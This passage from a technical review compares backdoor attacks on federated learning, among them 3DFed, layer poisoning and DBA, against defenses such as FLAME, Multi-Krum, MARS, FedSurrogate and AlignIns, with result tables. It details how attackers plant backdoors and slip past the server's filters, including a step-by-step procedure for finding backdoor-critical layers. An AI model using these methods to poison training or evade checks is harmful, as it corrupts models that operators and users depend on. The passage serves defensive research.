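| None | 77.17% | 96.76% | 100% | 99.68% | 93.70% |
| FLAME | 91.41% | 97.50% | 1.00% | 8.74% | 10.59% |
| FoolsGold | 73.08% | 96.29% | 100% | 9.71% | 91.00% |
| DeepSight | 62.30% | 98.85% | 10.59% | 99.94% | 74.15% |
| FLDetector | 74.01% | 95.20% | 100% | 9.96% | 88.64% |
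| RFLBAT | 74.53% | 92.02% | 100% | 9.33% | 10.39% |
| Multi-Krum | 85.06% | 97.27% | 100% | 9.69% | 10.01% |

The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support Li and colleagues' claim. None of the defenses came close to stopping 3DFed, and most of them rejected no malicious updates. The attack was also hard to detect from clean accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 84.37% under 3DFed without a defense, compared with 85.26% without attackers.

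On CIFAR-100, FLAME rejected every malicious update and stopped the backdoor completely. DeepSight reduced the success rate from 100% to 10.59%, although it rejected only a fifth of the malicious updates. Wan and colleagues don't explain either result, and their summary mentions only one exception to the older defenses' failure against 3DFed, a pruning method called FedCLP. The claim that 3DFed evades all five defenses is therefore too broad, even when the attacker controls a fifth of the clients.

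FLAME made the attack more successful on MNIST, probably because it removed only honest updates, judging by the rejection rates. With 20 clients, the smallest group FLAME can accept has 11 members, and the server kept 11 updates per round on average in all three tests of 3DFed. All 11 were honest on CIFAR-100, but on MNIST they included all four malicious updates and only seven honest ones, so the attackers supplied 36% of the averaged updates instead of 20%. Multi-Krum dropped four updates per round, all of them honest, which raised the attackers' share to 25%.

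Multi-Krum discarded none of the malicious updates, so the attack got past it without sacrificing a client. This is unexpected because a decoy should be an outlier. Perhaps the attackers sent no decoys in these rounds, or the decoys stood out only in a few directions and not in overall distance.

Comparing 3DFed with CerP gives some idea of what the additional disguises and the feedback contribute. CerP also constrains the malicious updates, but it has no decoys and doesn't learn from the server's response. On CIFAR-10, CerP got past FoolsGold and FLDetector and partly past DeepSight, but FLAME, RFLBAT and Multi-Krum stopped it, while 3DFed got past all six. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any one component, since CerP also changes the trigger and uses a different constraint.

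The individual figures may be unreliable. Wan and colleagues fixed the random seed and give one result per test, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs. They were also presenting a rival defense, which looks better when the older ones fail. DeepSight failed even against simple model replacement on CIFAR-10, where the attack's success rate was 99.94%. This suggests that the version they tested may have been poorly tuned, and if so, 3DFed's success against it means less.

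### Why more checks of the same kind may not help

In the same tests, 3DFed also defeated BackdoorIndicator, a newer defense in which the server teaches the global model a harmless extra task with unusual images. If a client then adds a backdoor with the same target label, its model should retain that task better than honest clients' models do. The defense caught at least 90% of the malicious updates under model replacement but none under 3DFed, whose success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97% to 98%. Wan and colleagues suspect that the constraints in 3DFed's training disrupt the effect that the defense relies on.

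Fenaux and colleagues offer a more general explanation for why combined defenses fail. They sort attacks by how far the average malicious update lies from the average honest one. Outlier filters, clipping and robust averages work against large deviations. The server can remove the effects of small deviations by retraining the finished model on clean data. A server that combines several filters may therefore still miss small deviations, just as a server with one filter does. With at most four malicious clients out of 20, Fenaux and colleagues broke 13 defenses that were of a single type or, in their view, poorly combined.

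Their attacker already knows the defense, whereas 3DFed's attackers have to infer the server's decision one round later. The same researchers recommend combining a filter such as FLAME or Krum with retraining, and report that their three best combinations withstood every attack they tried. But this requires the server to have a small clean dataset, such as 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. Wan and colleagues' defense, *MARS*, requires no data.

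### How MARS measures backdoor energy

Wan and colleagues argue that the older defenses fail because length, distance and similarity have no necessary connection with backdoors. They propose to measure how strongly each neuron reacts to the trigger. For neuron k, this "backdoor energy" is

BE_k = E ‖F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x))‖

where x is an ordinary input, δ(x) is the same input with the trigger added, F_k is the neuron's output and E is the average over inputs. The server can't compute this, because it has neither the clients' data nor the trigger. Wan and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit from Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For example, a neuron that multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results has a constant of 5, so a change of length 1 in the inputs changes its output by at most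 5.

The trigger changes the input, and each layer can magnify that change by at most its own constant. This gives

BE_k ≤ ‖f_k‖ · Π ‖f_i‖ · E ‖x − δ(x)‖

where ‖f_k‖ is the constant of neuron k, the product runs over the constants of all earlier layers, and the last factor is the average size of the trigger. Only the first factor differs between neurons in the same layer, so Wan and colleagues drop the other two and use ‖f_k‖ as the backdoor energy. The server can calculate it from the model's weights alone.

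This step weakens the claimed connection to backdoors. A neuron with large weights may react strongly to a trigger, but it may also react strongly to wheels or wings, and its Lipschitz constant is the same in both cases. The argument also covers only neurons in the same layer of one model, but the server compares different clients' models, and the dropped product can differ between them. The measure is still a statistic of the weights, and experiments have to show whether it detects backdoors.

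FedCLP provides some evidence that it does. The server removes the neurons with unusually high values of a similar measure from each client's model, then averages the models. This reduced 3DFed's success rate to 16.69% on MNIST, 7.55% on CIFAR-10 and 0.99% on CIFAR-100, so the removed neurons evidently mattered to the backdoor. But many of them also mattered to the main task, since clean accuracy was 13.6, 15.8 and 1.6 percentage points lower than with MARS.

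### Comparing the clients' models

MARS leaves the neurons in place and uses their energies only to decide which models to accept. The server takes the highest 5% of the energies in each layer of a client's model and joins them into one list. It then sorts the clients into two groups, so that clients in the same group have similar lists.

Ordinary distances are unsuitable for this because they compare lists position by position, and the backdoor may sit in different neurons in different models. Wan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two backdoored models, (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and an honest one, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The straight-line distance is 6.16 between the two backdoored models but only 5.48 between the first of them and the honest one. MARS uses the Wasserstein distance, which for lists of equal length is the average difference after sorting both lists. By this measure,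 the backdoored models are 0.4 apart, and the honest one is at least 2 from either.

The server accepts the group with the lower energy, even if it is the smaller one. If the two groups are less than 0.03 apart, it treats all clients as honest and accepts them all.

Against 3DFed, MARS rejected every malicious update on all three datasets. The attack's success rates were 9.72% on MNIST, 9.86% on CIFAR-10 and 0.97% on CIFAR-100, about the same as for a model without a backdoor. MARS also rejected 3.62% of the honest updates on MNIST, but none on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, it identified all the attackers even when they made up 95% of the clients, a situation in which a defense that trusts the majority would fail.

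### An attacker who knows about MARS

3DFed's disguises don't target backdoor energy. The attackers might learn from the indicators that the server had rejected their updates, but adjusting the noise or the decoys wouldn't necessarily help. But Li and colleagues designed 3DFed so that attackers can add new disguises, and an attacker who knew about MARS could add one that lowers the energy.

Wan and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on CIFAR-10 by adding a penalty on backdoor energy to the attackers' training loss. MARS still caught every malicious update when the penalty was weak. A stronger penalty gave the backdoored models less energy than the honest ones, so the server accepted every malicious update and rejected at least 97.5% of the honest updates. Clean accuracy fell to 10% and the attack success rate rose to 100%, which means the model gave every image the target label. An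 operator would notice this, so the attack was more sabotage than a hidden backdoor, but MARS failed to stop it.

They then changed the rule so that the server accepts the larger group instead of the one with lower energy. This version caught every malicious update at all the penalties they tried. But it works only when most clients are honest, so it gives up MARS's protection against a malicious majority. Neither version has been shown to handle both the penalties and a malicious majority.

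The penalty was also a crude disguise, because it pushed the energy as low as possible and made the attackers stand out for their unusually low energy. If an attacker matched the energy of honest models, the server would have no difference in energy to detect. Wan and colleagues did not test this, but 3DFed's attackers use feedback to make this kind of adjustment.

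## Layer poisoning: changing only the layers that carry the backdoor

3DFed's attackers train the backdoor into the whole model and then disguise it, but an attacker can also leave most of the model clean. A neural network is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023), Zhuang, Yu and colleagues found that a few layers, which they call backdoor-critical, often carry most of a backdoor. In their attack, layer poisoning, the malicious client takes only the critical layers from a backdoored model and the rest from clean models. Neurotoxin also restricts where the backdoor goes, but to make it last, while layer poisoning is meant to get the update past the server's checks.

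### The substitution test

To find the critical layers, the attacker trains the global model on clean data until it converges, then trains a copy of the result on poisoned data. This gives a clean model and a backdoored one with the same structure, and the attacker exchanges layers between them:

1. It replaces one layer of the backdoored model with the clean version and measures how far the attack success rate (ASR) falls. It then puts the layer back and tries the next one.
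2. It ranks the layers by these falls, largest first.
3. It copies backdoored layers into the clean model in this order until the ASR reaches a set share τ of the backdoored model's ASR. Zhuang and colleagues set τ to 0.95.

The layers copied in step 3 are the critical ones. The next table shows step 1 for an invented four-layer model, whose backdoored version has an ASR of 96%.

| Layer replaced with its clean version | ASR afterwards | Fall in points |
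|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 2 | 92% | 4 |
| 3 | 21% | 75 |
| 4 | 60% | 36 |

The target for step 3 is 0.95 × 96%, or 91.2%. Suppose that copying layer 3 into the clean model gives an ASR of 70%, and that adding layer 4 raises it to 93%. The attacker then stops and takes layers 3 and 4 as the critical layers.

In step 1, a clean layer may lower the ASR only because it fits badly with the layers around it. Step 3 therefore copies layers from the backdoored model into the clean one to test whether they can produce the backdoor there. This also finds backdoors that need several layers together.

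In a five-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, Zhuang and colleagues found a single critical layer, the weights of the first fully connected layer. Without it the backdoor failed, and copying it alone into the clean model was enough to make the backdoor work. In ResNet-18 they found between four and ten critical layers out of 62, depending on the learning rate and length of training. (They count a layer's weights and its biases separately.)

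The critical layers usually lie deep in the network, but their position depends on the trigger and the type of model. For pixel patterns on ResNet-18, they always included the output layer. A photo filter trigger had three critical layers, none of which was the output layer. A trigger that varies from image to image had seventeen. In BERT, a language model, they were mostly in the later attention blocks and did not include the output layer. The server's operator therefore can't know in advance which layers to check.

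### Building the malicious update

The attacker computes the average of the clean models trained on all the clients it controls. It then builds the model it submits from two formulas:

critical layers: λ · (backdoored layer) + max(0, 1 − λ) · (average clean layer)

other layers: average clean layer

With λ = 1, the critical layers come straight from the backdoored model. With λ = 0.5, they are halfway between the backdoored and average clean versions. A λ above 1 scales them up, much as in model replacement.

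Before submitting a poisoned model, the attacker simulates the server's check. It can't see the honest clients' models, so it runs the check on the poisoned model together with its own clean models. The method therefore needs several clients to supply clean models, even if the server selects only one of them in a round. If the check rejects the poisoned model, the attacker poisons fewer critical layers until the model passes. An attacker who doesn't expect the server to use a filter can still test against a strict one, such as FLAME or Multi-Krum.

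### Why the whole update looks ordinary

Suppose a model has one million weights, of which 20,000 (2%) belong to the critical layer. In an honest update, the change to each weight is the sum of a part shared by all honest clients and a part specific to that client, each with a typical size of 1. The shared parts cancel when the server compares two honest updates, so the squared distance between them is about 2 per weight, or 2,000,000 in total. Suppose also that the backdoor shifts every weight it touches by a further 3, in directions unrelated to honest training.

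If the attacker shifts the whole model, the squared distance between its update and an honest one is 2 + 9 = 11 per weight, or 11,000,000 in total. If it shifts only the critical layer, the extra 9 applies to 20,000 weights and adds 180,000. The distances below are the square roots of the totals, and the cosine similarities use the same invented numbers.

| Compared with an honest update | Distance | Cosine similarity |
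|---|---|---|
| Another honest update | 1,414 | 0.50 |
| Backdoor in the whole model | 3,317 | 0.21 |
| Backdoor in the critical layer only | 1,476 | 0.48 |
| The same, with the average of ten clean models in the other layers | 1,139 | 0.62 |

Restricting the backdoor to the critical layer brings the malicious update's distance from an honest one within about 4% of the normal distance between two honest updates. Averaging over ten clients then makes the attacker look more typical than the honest clients, because the quirks of the ten clients' data mostly cancel. Within the critical layer, though, the malicious update is still 2.35 times as far from an honest one as two honest ones are from each other.

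Even in a small layer, a large enough change can be detected. If the backdoor shifted the 20,000 weights by 20 instead of 3, the distance in the third row would more than double. Zhuang and colleagues saw this problem with subnet replacement, an older attack that overwrites about 3% of a model's weights. Its ASR on ResNet-18 was over 96% under plain averaging but below 5% under both Multi-Krum and FLAME.

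The critical layers aren't always small. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the critical layer of the five-layer network holds about 98% of its weights. Layer poisoning can't avoid detection on this network by leaving most weights clean, so the attacker has to make the change itself smaller. This fits the results, in which the attack worked best with λ at 0.5 on this network and at 1 on ResNet-18. On the five-layer network, FLAME detected the attack once λ exceeded 0.6, and Multi-Krum detected it once λ exceeded 0.7.

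### Tests against seven defenses

In the main experiments, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious. The server picked 10 clients in each of 200 rounds, always including exactly one attacker. Half of the attacker's data carried the trigger, a five-by-five-pixel square. The data were non-IID, with each class concentrated in one group of clients. The table gives average ASRs on CIFAR-10 for layer poisoning, for a plain attack that trains the whole model on poisoned data, and for DBA.

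| Defense | ResNet-18: plain | ResNet-18: DBA | ResNet-18: layer poisoning | VGG19: plain | VGG19: DBA | VGG19: layer poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.53% | 10.94% | 89.12% | 74.69% | 25.88% | 83.55% |
| Multi-Krum | 3.95% | 5.61% | 90.12% | 7.84% | 8.44% | 75.93% |
| FLAME | 7.22% | 3.88% | 90.15% | 7.78% | 7.33% | 60.72% |
| FLTrust | 75.84% | 15.11% | 71.52% | 67.30% | 15.88% | 65.44% |
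| RLR | 60.83% | 7.80% | 82.14% | 74.01% | 33.69% | 89.24% |
| FLDetector | 5.21% | 5.87% | 86.56% | 95.42% | 16.14% | 86.71% |
| FLARE | 6.24% | 6.62% | 53.72% | 94.45% | 8.18% | 70.23% |

In RLR, the server reverses the change to a weight if too few clients agree on the direction of that change. In FLARE, the server compares the outputs of the second-to-last layer across the clients' models.

The contrast is clearest for Multi-Krum and FLAME, which stopped the plain attack on both networks but not layer poisoning. On ResNet-18, Multi-Krum admitted the malicious update 93% of the time and an honest one only 34% of the time. The server kept four of the ten updates, so the attacker supplied almost a quarter of the average instead of a tenth. Multi-Krum selects central updates, and the malicious update is central because it is built partly from an average of clean models. FLAME also admitted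 93% of the malicious updates, but only 59% of the honest ones.

The results for FLTrust are much less certain. Over five repetitions, the ASR of layer poisoning had a standard deviation of about 30 points, and the plain attack did slightly better on average.

The comparison with DBA unfairly favors layer poisoning. DBA needs several attackers to plant the parts of its trigger, but here only one took part in each round. DBA's ASR on ResNet-18 was just 10.94% even without a defense, so its low ASR under the defenses is weak evidence that they work against it. The acceptance rates are better evidence, and they do show that DBA was easier to detect. On ResNet-18, Multi-Krum accepted 0.5% of its updates and FLAME accepted 3.5%.

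On the five-layer network, layer poisoning reached an ASR of about 75% under both Multi-Krum and FLAME, while the plain attack stayed below 0.4%. Without a defense, layer poisoning was the weaker attack, at 78.84% against 99.9%. RLR completely stopped layer poisoning on this network. Zhuang and colleagues got around RLR by flipping the sign of the change in the critical layers, so that the server's reversal restored the backdoor. This raised the ASR to 66.12%, but it failed on the larger networks, where RLR didn't reverse those weights.

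### What each part of the attack contributes

To test whether the choice of layers matters, Zhuang and colleagues poisoned the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers. With IID data, FLAME accepted 98.5% of these updates. The ASR on VGG19 was only 3.36%, compared with 83.86% for the critical layers, so the backdoor's success there evidently depends on which layers are poisoned. On ResNet-18, the random layers still reached 46.48%, compared with 89.9% for the critical layers. Some layers are thus more critical than others, but an attacker might still succeed by poisoning the remaining layers of a ResNet-18 if the server protected only the critical ones.

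Averaging and rehearsal mainly help malicious updates pass the filter. On ResNet-18 with non-IID data, the server admitted 51.8% of the malicious updates when the attacker used neither and 93.01% when it used both, but the ASR rose only from 87.63% to 90.74%. Apparently, an attacker who submits updates repeatedly can succeed even if the server rejects about half of them.

Zhuang and colleagues also compared layer poisoning with a penalty on the distance between the malicious model and the global one, adapted from 3DFed. They left out 3DFed's decoys and indicators because only one attacker took part in each round. With IID data on ResNet-18, the penalty alone achieved an ASR of 94.1% against FLAME, but Multi-Krum rejected every such update, however strong the penalty. The full 3DFed attack got past Multi-Krum in Wan and colleagues' tests, perhaps because four attackers took part in each round.

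Layer poisoning still worked when 2% of the clients were malicious and the attacker took part in every fifth round, but it failed when 1% were malicious and the attacker took part in every tenth. It also failed against Multi-Krum when the data were extremely uneven, although the model also did badly on its main task, with less than 40% accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues concede that layer poisoning probably can't plant a backdoor in a single round under a strict distance check, because a single-round attack requires scaling.

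### What other groups found

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested layer poisoning in *FedBAP*, which presents their own defense. They also used 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, but the server selected clients at random. The table shows the ASR averaged over the last 20 of 200 rounds.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: plain | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: layer poisoning | CIFAR-10, VGG19: plain | CIFAR-10, VGG19: layer poisoning | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: plain | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: layer poisoning |
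|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.88% | 91.29% | 60.16% | 85.06% | 98.50% | 76.57% |
| Krum | 1.27% | 93.96% | 49.19% | 2.28% | 1.24% | 64.39% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.08% | 20.53% | 22.18% | 61.82% | 4.23% | 91.36% |
| FLAME | 93.39% | 95.61% | 79.17% | 71.49% | 0.56% | 86.69% |
| FLTrust | 88.57% | 29.26% | 8.66% | 6.00% | 64.38% | 42.52% |
| RLR | 70.32% | 3.63% | 38.31% | 6.75% | 93.01% | 0.94% |

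The CIFAR-100 results support the original claim well. Multi-Krum and FLAME nearly eliminated the plain attack, but layer poisoning got past both. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. FLAME failed against both layer poisoning and the plain attack, which it had stopped in Zhuang and colleagues' tests. Multi-Krum held layer poisoning's average ASR to 20.53% on ResNet-18, though the ASR reached 87.11% in at least one of the 20 rounds. RLR stopped layer poisoning in all three settings, whereas Zhuang and colleagues had reported ASRs of 82% and 89% on the same two networks.

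Yan and colleagues also found that clean accuracy was lower under layer poisoning than under the plain attack, which could give the attack away. Without a defense, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 was 75.03% under layer poisoning and 85.77% under the plain attack. On CIFAR-100 it was 43.05% and 59.39%. Zhuang and colleagues say their attack doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and their figures without a defense support this. Under FLAME, however, accuracy was lower with layer poisoning than with the plain attack, by 4.6 points on ResNet-18 and 6.0 points on VGG19.

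A likely reason is that layers from different models don't fit together perfectly. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, try to fix this by training the transplanted layers a little further while keeping the others fixed. On ResNet-18, this raised the share of malicious updates that FLAME accepted from 57% to 89.5% and the ASR from 82.14% to 96.98%. They were promoting this variant and give results from the best run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Their 57% acceptance rate for the original attack is also far below the 93% Zhuang and colleagues reported, yet the backdoor still worked. When the server took the median or trimmed mean of each weight, the original attack still reached ASRs of 90% or more on ResNet-18.

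In both follow-up papers, then, layer poisoning usually gets past FLAME, while the results for Multi-Krum depend on the network and dataset.

### Checking every layer separately

If the backdoor stands out within its layer, the server could compare the clients layer by layer. Some defenses did this before layer poisoning existed. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023) scores each layer separately, on the grounds that joining all layers into one long list of numbers loses information. *FL-Defender* (2022) checks only the last layer, as FedGrad does, so it could miss backdoors whose critical layers lie elsewhere. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), clients compare the outputs of every layer of one another's models, because an attacker could put the backdoor in any layer left unchecked.

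Zhuang and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea by running Multi-Krum on each layer separately. Layer poisoning still reached an ASR of 87.32% on ResNet-18 and 94.8% on VGG19 with IID data, and 52.39% and 64.33% with non-IID data. The output layer stood out, but the other critical layers hardly differed from honest ones, so the server accepted them. But the non-IID rates were lower than the 90.12% and 75.93% under ordinary Multi-Krum. The layer-wise version may also have been more lenient, since, as described, it discards only f of the ten versions of each layer. If f was 2, as in the main tests, it kept eight, while the ordinary version kept four.

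The server also has to combine its findings from each layer into one decision. *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (2026) clusters suspicious clients at every layer and calculates the fraction of layers at which each client passes. An attacker that fails at four of 62 layers still passes at 94%, so a server relying on this fraction alone would need a very strict threshold. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024) avoids the problem by aggregating each layer separately, after removing part of every update.

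### FedSurrogate

*FedSurrogate*, a defense from May 2026, concentrates on the layers where clients disagree most. It works in three stages:

1. For each layer, the server calculates the average cosine distance between all pairs of clients' updates. It selects the five layers with the largest values relative to the median layer and clusters the clients on those layers alone. The largest cluster becomes the trusted group, and all other clients become suspects.
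2. The server scores how well each client's deeper layers align with the average update and combines the scores over the rounds. It uses them to remove outliers from the trusted group and to rescue suspects who were probably honest.
3. For each remaining suspect, the server replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client. It keeps the suspect's other layers but gives the repaired model a weight of only 0.3 in the average. Rescued clients get 0.7 and trusted ones 1.

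The server uses disagreement between clients instead of running the attacker's substitution test, which would require poisoned data. However, honest clients with unusual data can also disagree.

The description of stage 2 says that honest clients get high scores, but the published algorithm rescues suspects with low scores and removes trusted clients with unusually high ones. Anyone who implements the description literally might rescue the attackers.

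The main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. The data were non-IID (Dirichlet parameter 0.5). Across four image datasets and three attacks (a plain backdoor, DBA and Neurotoxin), *FedSurrogate* reports attack success rates below 2.1% and false-positive rates, the share of honest clients flagged as malicious, below 10%. FLAME, the closest defense in effectiveness, flagged 31% to 32% of honest clients.

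FLAME's rejection rate for honest clients probably results from its settings. If it keeps only 11 clients, as in Wan and colleagues' tests, and all of them are honest, it rejects five of the 16 honest clients, or 31.25%. A different cluster size might therefore narrow the gap between the two defenses. These rejections, along with the noise FLAME adds, may also partly explain its lower average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (83.30%, compared with 87.65%).

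Layer poisoning was not among those three attacks, but a separate test did include it, along with two attacks designed to evade this defense:

| Attack on FedSurrogate | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: false positives | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer poisoning | 1.08% | 16.4% | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| Penalty that aligns each layer with a clean update | 1.28% | 9.9% | 0.26% | 2.8% |
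| The same penalty, then submitting only the best-aligned layers | 2.54% | 3.1% | 0.22% | 1.2% |

FedSurrogate stopped layer poisoning, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 16.4% of the honest clients, more than the 10% in its headline claim. That is between two and three of the 16 honest clients per round. Flagging harms a client less than it does under FLAME, because part of the client's update still counts.

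Because the test includes no undefended run and no other defense, it can't show how strong the attack was in this setting or whether FLAME would have stopped it too. The description doesn't mention the attacker rehearsing against FedSurrogate, although rehearsal is part of the original attack. An attacker who rehearsed could drop the critical layers that led to detection, and the ResNet-18 results with randomly chosen layers suggest that the remaining ones might still carry much of the backdoor.

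## The attacks compared under the same defenses

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose one attack or one defense, each with its own clients, data and training schedule. If two papers report different success rates, either the attacks or the setups could explain the difference. Several studies avoid this problem by testing more than one attack against the same defenses.

### FLAME's own tests

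Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME against Constrain-and-Scale, DBA and edge-case attacks, among others. They reported that FLAME reduced Constrain-and-Scale's ASR to 0% on Reddit, CIFAR-10 and network traffic data. On CIFAR-10, it also reduced DBA's ASR from 93.8% to 3.2% and the edge-case attack's from 42.8% to 4.0%.

The attacks appear to have been tested in separate setups, judging by the clean accuracy. Without a defense, it was 89.8% on CIFAR-10 under Constrain-and-Scale, 84.3% under the edge-case attack and only 57.4% under DBA. With FLAME, it was 91.9%, 79.3% and 76.2%, respectively. DBA evidently damaged the main task as well as planting a backdoor, so a server's operator might have noticed it even without a defense. The tests support the claim that FLAME can stop each attack, but they don't show which is hardest to stop.

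### AlignIns's own tests

Xu and colleagues tested DBA, Neurotoxin and BadNets in the same setup. BadNets is a plain backdoor in which all attackers use the same pixel trigger, here a plus sign. Four of 20 clients were malicious, and the data were either IID or non-IID (Dirichlet parameter 0.5). The table shows the attack success rates when attackers poisoned half of their data. Clean accuracy comes from separate runs without an attack.

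| Data | Defense | Clean accuracy | BadNets | DBA | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | None | 89.47% | 67.61% | 70.42% | 79.40% |
| | Multi-Krum | 87.02% | 97.47% | 4.33% | 89.18% |
| | AlignIns | 88.64% | 2.21% | 2.14% | 2.20% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | None | 85.05% | 86.33% | 71.64% | 76.63% |
| | Multi-Krum | 70.89% | 95.57% | 53.81% | 1.22% |
| | AlignIns | 83.77% | 1.70% | 1.10% | 2.08% |
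| CIFAR-100, IID | None | 64.29% | 99.54% | 99.36% | 93.36% |
| | Multi-Krum | 51.28% | 1.54% | 1.54% | 99.87% |
| | AlignIns | 63.45% | 0.71% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | None | 63.33% | 99.63% | 99.74% | 97.18% |
| | Multi-Krum | 45.10% | 1.84% | 1.22% | 99.20% |
| | AlignIns | 59.18% | 0.54% | 0.42% | 1.09% |

AlignIns stopped all three attacks on both datasets. It reduced clean accuracy by about one point in three of the four settings and by 4.2 points on non-IID CIFAR-100. Multi-Krum reduced accuracy much more, by up to 18 points, and its protection was inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, it stopped DBA but not Neurotoxin when clients had similar data, and Neurotoxin but not DBA when they didn't.

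The share of poisoned data also affected how well Multi-Krum worked. On non-IID CIFAR-100, Multi-Krum stopped BadNets and DBA when attackers poisoned half of their data, but both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time when attackers poisoned 30%. A client that poisons less data probably sends an update closer to the honest ones, so Multi-Krum is more likely to keep it. Xu and colleagues report a single figure for each test, so chance may explain some of these differences.

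Xu and colleagues' version of Neurotoxin may be weaker than the original, since it avoids the 25% of weights that changed most in the previous round rather than the 1% to 5% that worked best for Zhang and colleagues. It still reached at least 76% without a defense, so it was strong enough for a meaningful test. Xu and colleagues did not measure how long the backdoors lasted after the attackers left. They also left FLAME out of the comparison, so their results can't show which of the two defenses is better.

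In another test of BadNets on CIFAR-10, the server picked 20 of 100 clients at random each round. AlignIns kept the ASR at 0.92% with IID data and 1.90% with non-IID data, with clean accuracies of 85.01% and 79.51%, respectively. AlignIns can therefore work without every client taking part in every round.

### Which part of AlignIns does the work?

AlignIns first compares each update with the global model, then checks the signs of its largest entries, and finally clips the updates that passed both tests. Xu and colleagues removed these steps one at a time and ran BadNets on CIFAR-10 again:

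| Steps in use | IID: ASR | Non-IID: ASR | Non-IID: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign check only | 2.88% | 94.07% | 80.65% |
| Comparison with global model only | 3.82% | 77.58% | 83.86% |
| Both checks | 2.04% | 47.04% | 83.65% |
| Both checks and clipping | 2.44% | 1.70% | 82.88% |

With IID data, either check alone is enough. With non-IID data, the two together still leave an ASR of 47.04%, and it takes adding clipping to bring it down to 1.70%. This is surprising because clipping limits an update's length, while the defense is built on the argument that direction reveals more than length. Xu and colleagues say that clipping also improves detection. It can't do so in the same round, because the server clips only after deciding which clients to reject, but it may keep the global model cleaner, which could make malicious updates easier to recognize in later rounds.

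The defense is also sensitive to its filtering radius, which by default is one standard deviation from the median. When Xu and colleagues raised this radius to two for both checks on non-IID CIFAR-10, the ASR of BadNets rose from 1.70% to 57.47%. Under the projected attack, halving the radius for the comparison with the global model also raised the ASR, from 2.31% to 63.60%. Xu and colleagues attribute the effect of small radii to the loss of honest updates and describe it as slight, which doesn't fit this result. On CIFAR-100, the ASR stayed below 1% at every setting they tried.

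An operator can't tune the radius by watching the ASR, because the operator doesn't know the trigger. In *FAROS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to Scope, an earlier defense that amplifies the larger entries of each update by a fixed power. An attacker can choose how much to favor stealth over effectiveness, so a fixed setting that works against one attacker may fail against another. They propose adjusting the setting each round to how widely the clients' updates are spread. AlignIns already does this in part by dividing by the standard deviation, but its radius stays fixed.

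### BackFed: the same attacks under random selection

BackFed, by Dao and colleagues, is a more independent test because it doesn't promote a particular defense. They first trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds without attackers, reaching a clean accuracy of 74.01%. Before starting the attack, they trained for another 300 rounds with the defense on so that the model could adjust to it. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each of the 300 attack rounds. The table shows average success rates over the last 30 rounds, including for A3FL, a newer attack that keeps optimizing its trigger against the current global model.

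| Defense | Fixed pattern | DBA | A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 37.8% | 96.9% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 60.5% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 99.6% |

These results contradict Nguyen and colleagues' findings for FLAME. Each attack succeeded more often under FLAME than without a defense, as the edge-case attack also did in the same benchmark. FLAME's poor detection of malicious updates explains the increase. In rounds with at least one attacker, an average of 1.5 of the ten clients were malicious. Under the fixed-pattern attack, FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. These figures imply that the server rejected about four clients per round, almost all honest, which raised the attackers' share of the averaged updates from about 15% to 23%.

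FLAME also rejected 39.3% of the clients in rounds without an attacker. This is close to the 40% it would reject if the server kept the smallest cluster FLAME allows, six clients out of ten. The rejection of honest clients is therefore largely built into FLAME.

Multi-Krum did best, but the server was given the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would have to estimate. That is also why Multi-Krum rejected no honest clients in rounds without an attacker, when the number was zero.

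On the FEMNIST handwriting dataset, FLAME detected more malicious updates than Multi-Krum, the reverse of their order on CIFAR-10. FLAME caught 69.4% under the fixed pattern and 79.4% under DBA, while Multi-Krum caught 26.3% and 36.8%. Both missed nearly all edge-case attackers, with FLAME detecting 7.0% and Multi-Krum 2.1%. Ranking defenses on CIFAR-10 alone would therefore be misleading.

Dao and colleagues conclude that DBA is ineffective under realistic conditions. Even without a defense, it was weaker than the fixed pattern, although both triggers had the same number of pixels. Its success rate on FEMNIST reached only 0.2%. They attribute this to random selection, which seldom brings the attackers together to plant all parts of the trigger. When they forced the attackers to take part together, as in the original experiments, DBA's success rate and durability increased.

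Random selection can't be the whole explanation, because Lian and colleagues also selected clients at random, yet on CIFAR-10 the split trigger worked almost as well as the full one at the end of the attack. The two studies also used different learning rates, trigger layouts and numbers of attackers, any of which could also have contributed. In both studies, splitting the trigger gave no general advantage.

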